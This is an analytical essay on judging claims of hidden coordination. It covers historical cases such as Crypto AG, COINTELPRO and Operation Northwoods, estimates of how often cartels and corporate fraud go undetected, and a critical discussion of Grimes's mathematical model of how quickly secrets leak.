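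Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic initially thought there was a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that intelligence services had weakened the machines. Suppose the confirmed minutes were 20 times as likely if this was true as if it was false, and the insider's account twice as likely. The odds become 40 to 4, or about 91%. A more cautious reader who gave the minutes a factor of only 5 would still reach 71%.

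The same evidence did much less to show that the CIA owned the company. Mackebee could have attended that meeting whether the CIA owned Crypto AG or only paid it to cooperate, as it had paid Hagelin in the 1960s, so the likelihood ratio of the minutes between those two explanations is close to 1. The shareholding suggested a German interest, but Siemens's involvement seemed to explain it, as the planners had intended. A careful outsider could therefore have been fairly confident of the rigging, suspicious of a German state interest, and unsure about the CIA's ownership. Der Spiegel placed the suspected manipulation before the end of the 1980s, so its readers had little reason to think it was still going on.

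Later reactions fit this division. Madsen (1998), in *Crypto AG*, accused the company of rigging its machines to transmit the key along with the message. Crypto Museum has found only one device that worked this way. The company could truthfully have denied Madsen's account of the rigging while its machines were still easy to break. When the ownership became public, Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the backdoors had been known for a long time and that only the documents were new. Yet Andreas Linde, who bought the company's international business in 2018, had dismissed the allegations as "just rumors". He assumed that the governments still buying the machines had tested them, and each of those governments could have assumed the same about the others.

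### COINTELPRO

The FBI's campaign against domestic political groups was a different kind of secret, because many of the people who carried it out understood what they were taking part in. The bureau began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in 1956 to disrupt the US Communist Party. It later also targeted the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black political groups and the student left.

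FBI agents sent anonymous letters to spouses and employers, planted stories in newspapers and spread false rumours that loyal members of targeted groups were informers. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a tape from its hidden microphones, with a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. In 1969 its Chicago office, posing as a friendly stranger, wrote to the leader of a street gang that the Black Panthers wanted him dead, hoping he would retaliate.

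On the night of 8 March 1971, eight people broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents, which they began mailing to newspapers and politicians. One was a routing slip with the word "COINTELPRO" on it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the COINTELPRO programme seven weeks later. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked what the word meant, sued for the records and received the first of them in December 1973.

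The full account came from a Senate committee under Frank Church, which could demand the FBI's files and question its officials. In its final report in 1976, the committee called the programme "a sophisticated vigilante operation" against political speech. The files were unusually complete because local offices had to propose each action in writing and wait for headquarters to approve it. They sent in 3,247 proposals, and headquarters approved 2,370.

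Even these files leave some accusations open. In December 1969 Chicago police shot dead Fred Hampton, a Black Panther leader, during a raid on his flat. An FBI informant had supplied a floor plan, and the bureau paid him a bonus afterwards. Both facts are on record, but no document yet released proves that anyone at the FBI intended Hampton's death.

### Operation Northwoods

In March 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, sent Defence Secretary Robert McNamara a list of pretexts for invading Cuba. They suggested staging attacks on the American base at Guantánamo Bay, blowing up a US ship there and blaming Cuba, and running a terror campaign in Florida that would look like the work of Cuban communists. They also described how to fake the shooting down of an airliner by swapping it for an unmanned copy.

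The memorandum is genuine. A board reviewing records related to the Kennedy assassination released it in 1997, 35 years after the chiefs signed it. But it is a request, and nothing in the released records shows that anybody approved it. No ship blew up at Guantánamo, and the United States did not invade Cuba. Three days after the date on the memorandum, President Kennedy told the chiefs' chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, that he was not discussing the use of American forces. Later that year he moved Lemnitzer to a NATO command.

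If the chiefs had carried out the plan, we would expect to find orders to particular units, spending on the unmanned aircraft and news reports of the staged attacks. The proposal would exist whether or not they carried it out. Even at the FBI, where headquarters approved 73% of COINTELPRO proposals, a burglar who stole a single proposal and assumed that the FBI had gone ahead would have been wrong at least a quarter of the time. The approval rate for plans to deceive the whole country into a war was presumably far lower.

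People who believe that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 often cite Northwoods. It shows that senior officers once put such an idea in writing, which makes it a little easier to believe that others might. But the plan went no further, and Northwoods contains no information about 2001.

### Who knew, and what they wrote down

| | Crypto AG | COINTELPRO | Northwoods |
|---|---|---|---|
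| Active | 1970–2018 | 1956–1971 | Proposed 1962, never carried out |
| Who knew | Officers of the two agencies, a few executives, some allied services | FBI headquarters and agents in local offices | Senior officers, planners and a few civilian officials |
| Main written proof | Internal CIA and BND histories | Proposals and approvals for each action | One memorandum with attachments |
| Who exposed it | Journalists with leaked histories | Burglars, a reporter and a Senate committee | A government review board |
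| Time from start to proof | 50 years | 15 years to the first document, 20 to the Senate report | 35 years |

Compartmentalisation suited Crypto AG because most employees could do their jobs without knowing the secret. They could build or sell a rigged machine while believing that it was sound. An FBI agent who forged a letter knew it was fake, so COINTELPRO depended on the loyalty of everyone involved. It still lasted nearly fifteen years before outsiders broke into an FBI office and stole files. Most of the burglars stayed anonymous for 43 years, until Betty Medsger, who had reported on the files in 1971, named them with their consent in *The Burglary* (2014).

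How long an operation stayed hidden, and so how quickly secrets seem to leak, depends on what counts as exposure. For Crypto AG, an insider told the police after seven years, the press had solid evidence of the rigging after 25, and the public learned who owned the company after 50.

In all three cases the decisive proof was the agencies' own paperwork. Headquarters needed records to control local offices, much as cartel members wanted one another's sales figures. But such records survive partly by luck. In 1982 a CIA officer searched Hagelin's study with his permission and removed the incriminating papers. The Swiss intelligence service destroyed files from foreign partners as late as 2011–14, against the rules. The GPDel found what it needed on Crypto AG in a converted bunker, and the service's director learned the files were there only after more than a year in office.

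## How common is hidden coordination?

The cartels and operations described so far all came to light. To judge a new claim, we also need some idea of how many others stayed hidden and how many accusations were wrong.

These questions need two base rates. One is how often groups in a given position collude, such as the share of towns where the petrol stations have a cartel. The other is how often people who allege collusion are right. In the invented petrol example, 5% of towns had a cartel, and drivers who accused the owners after a matching price rise were right 7% of the time. If drivers accused the owners only after finding a signed price agreement, nearly all of them would be right, even though cartels would be no more common.

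### Finland's legal cartels

Some of the best evidence on how often firms collude comes from Finland, where they had little reason to hide it. Apart from rigged tenders, Finland did not ban cartels until 1993, and a government office kept a register of them from the late 1950s. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) followed 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990 and found that 134 of them (69%) had at least one nationwide cartel at some point. They could not tell whether the other 59 had one.

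The register was incomplete because some cartels signed up years after they began and others dissolved without telling anyone. In about 80% of cases, the researchers did not know whether a given industry had a cartel in a given year. They therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that changes over time and can be observed only some of the time, in this case whether an industry has a cartel. The model assumes that the register may have gaps but contains no errors.

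The model has four unknowns. In a given year, an industry without a cartel forms one with probability *f*, and an existing cartel survives with probability *s*. The register reveals a cartel with probability *v* when there is one, and reveals the absence of a cartel with probability *w* when there is none.

When the register showed no cartel in one year, it showed none the next year in 59.5% of cases and a cartel in 19.4%. When it showed a cartel, it showed one again the next year in 63.2% of cases and none in 11.2%. Each percentage is the chance that something happened multiplied by the chance that the register revealed it:

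w(1 − f) = 0.595 and vf = 0.194

vs = 0.632 and w(1 − s) = 0.112

Solving the four equations gives f = 0.26 and s = 0.86. An industry without a cartel had about a one-in-four chance of forming one each year, and an existing cartel had an 86% chance of lasting another year.

The full model lets these chances vary with the economy and the law, and its averages are similar. By its estimates, about 10% of the industries had a cartel in 1951 and nearly all did by the late 1980s.

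The last figure depends heavily on the later years. If f and s stay constant, the share of industries with a cartel settles at f / (f + 1 − s). Hyytinen and colleagues write that f = 0.26 and s = 0.88 lead to 87%, but the formula gives 68%. Their averages for the years after 1970, 0.41 and 0.915, give 83%. By then the Finnish state was pushing firms to cooperate. Exporters to the Soviet Union took part in joint trade negotiations, and price-control officials encouraged firms to apply together for permission to raise prices.

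The registered cartels seem to have behaved like typical cartels. Of the nationwide manufacturing cartels whose contracts the researchers could study, 71% fixed prices, and industries had higher margins when the model gave them a higher probability of having a cartel.

So when the law allowed it, most Finnish manufacturers had both the motive and the ability to collude, which counts against the idea that rivals are too selfish to cooperate for long. But a firm that can register its cartel doesn't have to meet in secret or worry about informers, so we can't infer from the Finnish figures how many firms collude where it is illegal.

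### Do authorities catch 15% of cartels a year?

People often quote an estimate that authorities in countries that ban cartels catch 13 to 17% of them each year. The economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard made this estimate in 1991, based on how long 184 cartels had lasted, all of which the US government had successfully prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. If cartels last six years on average, about one in six ends each year.

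Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, explain why this is a misreading, one that Harrington admits he once made. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out, and the durations give only the combined rate. From 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985, they estimate that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending in any given year, from either cause.

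The share of cartels that the authorities ever discover depends on three chances. Let *k* be the yearly chance that a cartel collapses by itself, *q* the yearly chance that the authorities catch it if it hasn't collapsed, and *b* the chance that they discover it in the year of its collapse. The share discovered is then

((1 − k)q + kb) / (k + q − kq)

The denominator is the chance that a cartel ends in a given year, and the numerator is the chance that it ends that year and the authorities find out about it.

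Suppose that cartels that collapse by themselves always escape, so b = 0, and start with 1,000 cartels. If k = 0.12 and q = 0.057, 120 collapse in the first year and the authorities catch 50 of the other 880. In all, 170 cartels have ended, and the authorities caught about 30% of them. If instead k = 0.02 and q = 0.153, 20 collapse and the authorities catch 150 of the other 980. Again 170 have ended, but the authorities caught 88% of them. These percentages are the same every year, so they also hold over the cartels' whole lives.

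The caught cartels would last equally long whether the authorities discover three in ten cartels or nearly nine in ten, so nobody can tell the discovery rate from their durations.

The value of b matters too. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* (Veljanovski, 2023) found that in about half of the Commission's cases, the firms had apparently stopped colluding before anyone reported them. If half of all discoveries are of cartels that have already collapsed, then kb equals (1 − k)q, and the 30% in the first case rises to 59%.

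Some writers have stretched the estimate further by treating a yearly detection rate as the share of cartels ever detected. Harrington and Wei quote a law review article stating that only 13 to 17% of American cartels are detected, and a 2014 court brief putting the undetected share above two-thirds. But even if the authorities caught 15% of active cartels each year, a cartel that would otherwise last six years would have a 62% chance of being caught (1 − 0.85⁶).

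Researchers have since applied Bryant and Eckard's method to other countries. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, estimated a 10.7% chance of detection a year and warned that the method cannot separate detection from collapse. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, estimated 25% for Peru, with a range of 18 to 31%, from 44 cartels that lasted 3.5 years on average.

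Peru also shows how odd the results can be. When Galano and García Oré split their cases by period, the method estimated a yearly detection rate of 61% under the country's first competition law and 17% under its successor, even though no firm applied for leniency under the first law. The cartels from that period were shorter, and the method gives a higher detection rate when cartels are shorter. Galano and García Oré point out this mechanical link and note that the 61% estimate is very imprecise.

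The estimated probability of detecting a cartel affects fines. Peru's competition authority follows a rule that divides a cartel's illegal profit by this probability. For a profit of $10 million, the fine is about $18.5 million if the probability is 54%, the average that the authority has assumed, and $40 million if it is 25%. If 25% is too high, as Galano and García Oré believe, the fine should be larger still.

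Durations can also mislead because the cartels we know about may differ from the rest. Harrington and Wei show that this can bias the average duration in either direction. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, which raises the average among known cartels, while clumsy cartels get caught early and are overrepresented, which lowers it. Harrington and Wei estimate that the average for known cartels is at most 10% too high or 15% too low, but this depends on assumptions about how stability and clumsiness vary among undiscovered cartels.

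Some cartels are good at hiding. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) describes road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino who met regularly to share out contracts according to each firm's costs, so their bids looked much like competitive ones and tests based on costs missed the cartel.

Even combined, the American and Finnish results leave the share of industries with a cartel very uncertain. If illegal cartels end at a rate of 17% a year, the share depends on how often new ones form. It settles at about 6% if the formation rate is 1% a year, 23% if it is 5%, and 60% if it is 26%, the Finnish rate. Harrington and Wei left formation out of their estimates because so little is known about it.

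### Counting firms like fish

Ecologists use the capture-recapture method to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. If you catch, mark and release 100 fish in a pond, and 20 of the 100 you catch later have marks, then about a fifth of the fish are marked and the pond holds roughly 500. Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, applied this method to firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels and concluded that the authorities discover "less than a fifth of cartelising firms".

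The working paper behind that result, Ormosi's *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011), covers 492 firms that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, 94 of them repeat offenders. The simple pond calculation does not work because firms come and go, so Ormosi estimates two probabilities. One is the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next, meaning that it still exists, has not given up collusion for good and has not learned to escape detection altogether. The other is the chance that the Commission catches a catchable firm in a given year.

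The Commission might catch a firm in year one, miss it in year two and catch it again in year three. In this simplified example, *r* is the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next, *p* is the chance that the Commission catches a catchable firm in a given year, and neither changes. Given the first catch, the probability of this history is r(1 − p) × rp, because the firm had to remain catchable twice, escape once and then get caught. The method combines similar expressions for every firm to find the values of *r* and *p* that make all the histories together most probable.

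The estimated yearly chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%. Only 29% of firms remained catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in each year after that.

Ormosi's "less than a fifth" is also a yearly rate, and it describes only firms that the Commission caught at least once. He treats it as an upper limit, reasoning that firms it never caught must be harder to catch. That is plausible, but even at a low yearly rate, the authorities could eventually catch far more than a fifth.

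The method also assumes that all previously caught firms are equally easy to catch in a given year, and that catching one firm doesn't affect the chance of catching another. The second assumption is clearly false in some cases, because members of one cartel usually get caught together, and an investigation of one cartel can lead to another, as happened with lysine, citric acid and vitamins. Ormosi counted several cartels found in one investigation as a single capture, and his tests suggested that the remaining error was tolerable.

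The meaning of a second capture is less clear. In Veljanovski's later decade of Commission cases, only seven of 272 firms were repeat offenders, but 46 faced prosecution for more than one infringement. A conglomerate whose divisions belong to several cartels at once can be caught repeatedly without ever returning to collusion. Ormosi acknowledges that counting whole firms instead of divisions overstates the chance of capture.

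These doubts also affect estimates of the harm cartels do. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, conclude that the law deters at least half of all potential harm from cartels, and that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. They assume that the authorities detect between 10 and 33% of cartels, a range drawn from earlier studies. In their simplest calculation, a detection rate of 33% means that undetected harm is 0.67 / 0.33, or twice the detected harm. If the true rate were 59%, undetected harm would be only about 0.7 times the detected harm.

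### Corporate fraud, coups and elections

Corporate fraud is easier to estimate, because people once searched for it closely at a large group of companies. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared the fraud exposed at these companies with the fraud exposed at other large American companies. They concluded that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

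The normal detection rate is below a third if the new auditors and everyone else watching Andersen's former clients still missed some fraud, and above a third if those clients were more dishonest than other companies. A fraud may need only one dishonest executive, so the 10% overstates how many companies have a conspiracy at the top.

Researchers have mostly counted the covert operations that are on record. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) lists 64 covert attempts by the United States to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, against six open ones. When the United States tried to remove a government in those years, it nearly always did so secretly. But working out what share of the world's coups had American help would also require a list of all the coups.

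In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Dov Levin found that the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened in about one in nine competitive national elections between 1946 and 2000. Nearly two-thirds of these interventions were covert, so covert intervention occurred in around 7% of the elections. His definition of intervention includes acts such as secretly funding a party, so 7% is a poor starting estimate of how likely it is that a foreign power altered the vote count.

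Both totals are probably too low because they leave out operations that remain secret. They also come from the Cold War or soon after, and the two superpowers of that period may not be typical of other governments.

### How often are the accusations right?

Very few people have counted how often allegations of collusion turn out to be true. The closest figures come from competition authorities. In the decade Veljanovski studied, the European Commission issued decisions against 46 cartels and closed nine investigations without finding an infringement, a success rate of 84%. It also carried out 17 dawn raids that led to no published decision. Counting those raids as failures lowers the rate to 64%, though some may overlap with the closed investigations or may yet produce a decision.

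These rates are almost no help in judging the driver's accusation, because whistleblowers had won full immunity in all but two of the 46 cartels. A firm has little reason to confess to a cartel that never existed, but a motorist who sees three matching signs may easily be mistaken. Even a rate of 64% therefore applies to claims that already had strong evidence behind them.

Closing a case also doesn't show that the claim was false. The Commission once dropped a preliminary investigation of fashion houses that had proposed changes to sales periods and discounts. Foo Yun Chee reports in The Business of Fashion that a spokesperson called the closure "not a finding of compliance or non-compliance" and said new evidence could reopen the case. The Commission also raided three French water companies in 2010 and later closed that case for lack of sufficient evidence. PYMNTS reported the closure under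 the headline *France probe closed into water servicers no evidence of collusion found*, which misstates insufficient evidence as no evidence.

The Commission's investigations of firms suspected of abusing a dominant position give a rough comparison. *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Jurisprudence* (2025) found that over 20 years the Commission closed 20% of its formal investigations of this kind without a finding, about half of them because the evidence was too weak. But these cases usually concern the open conduct of a single firm, so the authority can establish what happened more easily than in cases of hidden coordination.

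The number of cases alone can't show how common cartels are. The OECD reports that cartel investigations, decisions and dawn raids fell between 2015 and 2024 across the countries it follows. But 20 cases a year could be 20% of 100 cartels or 10% of 200, so a fall in cases could mean fewer cartels or more cartels escaping detection.

### Choosing a reference class

To turn these figures into prior odds for a particular claim, we have to choose a reference class, the group of similar cases whose base rate we use. A bad choice can make the odds wrong by a wide margin. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025), a study of software that detects collusion, uses 5,886 tenders from 13 markets in seven countries, of which 2,261 (38%) were collusive. We can't use 38% as the base rate for public tenders in general, because 12 of the 13 markets had a known cartel, and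 such software needs many rigged bids to learn from.

The choice of reference class should therefore not depend on whether the sellers coordinated. For a driver who has noticed some matching prices, "markets that the authorities investigated" and "scandals I have read about" both fail this test. A better class consists of cases that share the features we knew before seeing the evidence, such as the number of sellers, the product and whether the law bans cartels.

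The starting estimate should also leave out the evidence we are about to weigh. If we start from towns where petrol prices often match, we have already counted the matching prices, so we can't also multiply the odds by their likelihood ratio.

The reference class also has to match the exact claim. The chance that an industry has a cartel at some point in 40 years is much higher than the chance that it has one today. Both are higher than the chance that a particular pair of firms agreed on a particular price last March.

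A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. For three-station towns whose owners belong to the same football club, there is probably no data. A practical solution is to try several reasonable classes and see whether the conclusion changes. The table does this for the petrol stations, using the invented likelihood ratios from earlier of 4 for matching prices on a morning without a wholesale jump and a further 40 for phone calls the night before.

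| Starting probability of a cartel | After matching prices | After the phone calls as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 62% |
| 5% | 17% | 89% |
| 20% | 50% | 98% |

When matching prices are the only evidence, the choice of class matters more than the evidence does. Adding the phone calls makes a cartel more likely than not from all three starting points. A driver and a station owner who disagree about the starting figure would learn more from the phone records than from arguing about it.

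## What does it prove when nobody has talked?

Many people answer claims of hidden coordination by saying that someone would have talked by now. Brian Keeley argued this way about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which some people believe involved agents of the federal firearms bureau. Keeley found it impossible to believe that every agent stationed there would have kept this secret, even from a lover or a relative. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross calls this "the argument from loose lips".

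Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, regard some reasoning from a lack of evidence as legitimate reasoning about probabilities, though logic textbooks often treat it as a fallacy. They consider the textbook examples weak arguments, not unsound ones.

Silence is stronger evidence against a claim the more likely it is that a real secret would have come out by now. Let *L* be that likelihood. The probability of silence is 1 − *L* if the claim is true and nearly 1 if it is false, since false confessions are rare. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore about 1 − *L*, and by Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of the claim by that ratio. If *L* is 95%, silence divides the odds by about 20, but if *L* is 5%, it hardly changes them.

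### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate L. Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. One person keeps quiet for the year with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in the year is therefore

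φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a steady yearly rate of leaks, or hazard, and applies the standard formula for random events that happen at a steady rate. After *t* years, the probability that the secret has come out is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

He assumes that a single leak is enough to expose the secret, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that did come out. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected internet users' data. In the Tuskegee study, doctors from the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin after it had become the cure. Peter Buxtun, who had worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI revealed that the bureau's laboratory had been using unsound forensic methods. At least 26 of its 28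 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. Setting that chance, L, to 0.5 gives φ = 0.693 / t. PRISM lasted about six years, so φ is 0.116 and the whole group had an 88.4% chance of getting through a year without a leak. The NSA had about 30,000 staff, so taking the 30,000th root of that chance and subtracting it from 1 gives p = 0.00000409.

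| Scandal | People counted | Years hidden | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four leaks per million people per year, because it favours the conspirators. He applied it to the belief that NASA faked the Moon landing of 1969. At its peak in 1965, NASA employed 411,000 people. If all of them knew, φ is 0.81 and the probability of exposure passes 95% after 3.7 years. By the same method, if 22,000 staff at the World Health Organisation and the main US public health agency were hiding a danger from vaccines, the probability would pass 95% after about 35 years. If eight drug companies with 714,000 staff were hiding a cure for cancer, it would do so after 3.2 years.

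### The correction

Grimes also considered secrets whose keepers die over time. In one example, 5,000 people know at the start and the number halves every ten years. His original formula made the probability that the secret had come out rise to 12% after 14 years and then fall, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. Three days after publication, a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), compared the fall to dead patients coming back to life if you wait long enough.

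The formula had used the latest headcount as if it had applied from the start. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the hazard added up over the whole period:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt)

By this formula, the probability in the example is 20% after 14 years and levels off at about 30%. The Moon result still holds, because Grimes assumed that a constant number of people would have to keep up the hoax.

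The correction changed one published limit. Grimes had written that a one-off plot with about 650 participants would run a 5% risk of exposure, and the corrected number is 1,328. The limit rose only because the new figure covers just the first ten years. Over the participants' whole lives, the corrected formula puts it below 400.

A smaller problem is that φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the formula never gives a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. If it allowed for more than one leak a year, the chance of exposing the Moon hoax would reach 95% after 1.8 years instead of 3.7. This mistake also makes secrets look easier to keep, but the effect disappears when few people know the secret.

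### How many people would have to know?

The Moon result depends on counting everyone at NASA. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, sees no good reason to do so, noting that NASA is part of the federal government and nobody would count all federal employees. He suggests that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed a hoax. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues more generally that a plot can use many people while only a few know its aim, as happened at Crypto AG for decades.

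How long a secret is likely to last depends heavily on how many people know it. The table gives the time until the chance of exposure reaches 95% under Grimes's formula, at the lowest and highest leak rates from the three scandals he used.

| People who know | Years at the lowest rate | Years at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 411,000 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 22,000 | 35 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 730 | 14 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 42 |
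| 100 | 7,300 | 124 |

If 300 people knew that the Moon landing was fake, the probability that one of them would have exposed it between 1969 and 2026 is 7% at the lowest leak rate and 98% at the highest. Silence would therefore leave the odds of a hoax almost unchanged at the lowest rate but divide them by more than fifty at the highest.

The lowest rate, however, is a poor match for a group of 300. It is so low because Grimes divided one leak among all 30,000 NSA staff, many of whom had presumably never heard of PRISM. He did this on purpose, since a larger headcount lowers p and makes a secret look easier to keep. For NASA, a larger headcount makes exposure look more likely, and Dentith accuses him of moving the goalposts. But anyone who replaces the 411,000 with the few who would have known should also replace the 30,000 with those who knew about PRISM.

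If 300 people knew about PRISM (an invented figure), then p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, is about 409 per million. At that rate, 300 people who had faked the Moon landing would have faced a 95% chance of exposure within 26 years. If 3,000 people had known each secret, the result would still be 26 years, because the two headcounts cancel. When the headcounts are equal, the result depends only on PRISM's record, which is an even chance of exposure every six years.

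So the exact value of p matters less than the comparison with known cases. We can compare a new claim with a secret that came out, and ask whether as many people would have to know and whether they would be as likely to expose it.

Some theories need very few people. Ross sketches a version of the Kennedy assassination theory in which a few CIA officers arranged the killing, and Allen Dulles, a former head of the agency, steered the official inquiry away from them. He doesn't endorse this theory, but argues that even if 100 people had been involved, Grimes's lowest rate gives only a 4% chance of exposure in a century, so silence alone can't rule it out.

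Keeley thought that such plots would have to grow, because believers explain each failed investigation by adding the investigators to the plot. Ross replies that conspirators could deceive the investigators instead. That works only for some theories. He argues that Holocaust deniers, for instance, would have to count the four governments that prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg as conspirators and explain away more than 50,000 recorded interviews, mostly with Jewish survivors.

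### Do the three scandals measure the right thing?

Dentith objects that none of the three whistle-blowers was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst each discovered what other people were doing and objected to it. Hagen accepts this but thinks Grimes has a fair answer, which is that all three worked inside the institutions and employees are more likely than strangers to find out. On this reading, p measures how often employees discover and expose their institution's secrets. The relevant headcount then includes both the people who share the secret and those who could stumble on it, and nobody knows how to count the second group.

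A harder objection to answer is that Grimes could only use secrets that had come out. Hagen credits the philosopher David Coady with pointing out that nobody can list undiscovered secrets, so nobody knows what share of all secrets has been exposed. Undiscovered cartels cause the same difficulty. Ross adds that secrets that last may differ from those that don't, perhaps because the people behind the lasting ones choose members more carefully or threaten them more.

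Grimes concedes that this might make his p too high. He thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it, and notes that even fairly small plots such as Watergate came out quickly. He may be right about ordinary government secrets, but we can't check, and there are very few known cases. The highest of his three estimates is 60 times the lowest, and one of the three depends heavily on the choice of start date. He dated the FBI scandal from 1992, when Whitehurst began complaining to his superiors. Dating it from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would have cut that estimate from 245 leaks per million to 21.

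Hagen makes a similar complaint about Tuskegee. Grimes counted 25 years, starting in 1947, because he considered the study unethical from the point when doctors withheld penicillin. But the doctors had deceived the men about their illness since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 per million, which raises the predicted time to expose a Moon landing hoax from 3.7 years to 4.6.

Hagen also thinks the corrected figure refutes the model, because thousands of people kept a secret for four decades. But the 6,700 is a modern count of officers in the entire health service, while the study belonged to one small division. The doctors also published their findings in medical journals and concealed the truth only from the men themselves. The study fits the definition of hidden coordination, but it isn't good evidence that thousands of people can stay silent.

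The model also assumes that each person's silence is independent of everyone else's and of their own past silence. Ross rejects both assumptions. Someone who has kept a secret for 20 years will probably keep it for another, so later years of silence add less evidence than the early ones. Leaders can also threaten the others into silence. People can also make each other more likely to talk, as when cartel members race to report under a leniency programme.

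Finally, Coady points out that a plot can succeed even if it is exposed. Many plots need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim, so a high rate of exposure wouldn't show that people rarely conspire. His point matters less for judging a claim about events long past, because there we need to know whether the secret would have come out by now.

### People who talked and were not believed

Several people spoke out about NSA surveillance before Snowden came forward with documents. Hagen recalls that in 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out. Congress took some interest and newspapers ran some stories, but little changed, and the government prosecuted Drake.

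In the other scandals, too, insiders spoke up before the public knew. Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before the press reported on it. A group that included another health service employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about it to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors and lost his job before investigators supported his claims. Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss police the truth about the company 43 years before the public learned it.

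These cases contradict Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. They undermine his numbers less, because he measured the time until the public accepted the story, not until someone first spoke. His p is therefore an estimate of how often a person successfully exposes a secret. It will still be too high for secrets that leave no documents, since an insider with only a story to tell is easier to dismiss.

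When people say that nobody has talked, often somebody has. According to Hagen, E. Howard Hunt, a CIA officer convicted over Watergate, claimed on his deathbed to have been marginally involved in a plot to kill Kennedy. Lloyd Jowers said he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King, and a jury in a civil case believed him, but the government did not. Hagen cites these statements to show that confessions don't settle such disputes, not that the statements were true.

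A famous crime attracts confessions whether or not there was a plot, so a confession without supporting evidence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Evidence that other people can examine, like the tapes in the Watergate and lysine cases, usually settles the matter. The argument from silence should therefore start from the lack of such evidence, and only after people have looked for it. 1000-Word Philosophy also includes the condition that people have looked.

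### Secrets that outsiders can test

The best reply to the critics concerns claims about science. In his first paper, Grimes argued that a few scientists could not falsify the evidence on climate change for long, because others would examine their data and find the fraud. Most of the field would have to join in to keep it hidden.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) develops this reply by applying the corrected model to claims such as that the pandemic was a hoax or that 5G phone signals cause the disease. If the staff of 20 public health bodies, about 53,000 people, were hiding a hoax alone, the chance of exposure would reach 95% after 740 weeks, or about 14 years. If the researchers who publish on the disease also had to take part, it would reach 95% after 97 weeks. If ten telecoms companies with 2.1 million employees were hiding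 harm from 5G, it would reach 95% after 20 weeks.

These headcounts have the same weakness as NASA's. Grimes answers that compartmentalisation doesn't help when outsiders can test the claim. China's scientists or Pfizer's managers might keep a secret from their own staff, but they can't stop laboratories elsewhere from studying the virus. Its genome was public by 10 January 2020, and Grimes reports that it contains no sign of tampering. Researchers would also have little reason to stay quiet. Journals prefer positive findings, so a scientist who found a link between 5G and the disease could publish more easily than one who found none.

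This is a strong argument against a hoax, and it doesn't rely on p. It does require the secret to leave traces that anyone with the right equipment can find, and some secrets don't. Hagen imagines scientists at Merck who discover a cure for cancer and managers who bury it. Researchers at other companies couldn't notice this by checking published results, because Merck would have published none. They might find the same cure themselves, but that could take decades. Similarly, the genome is evidence against an engineered virus, but it can't show whether a few laboratory workers hid an accident with a natural one.

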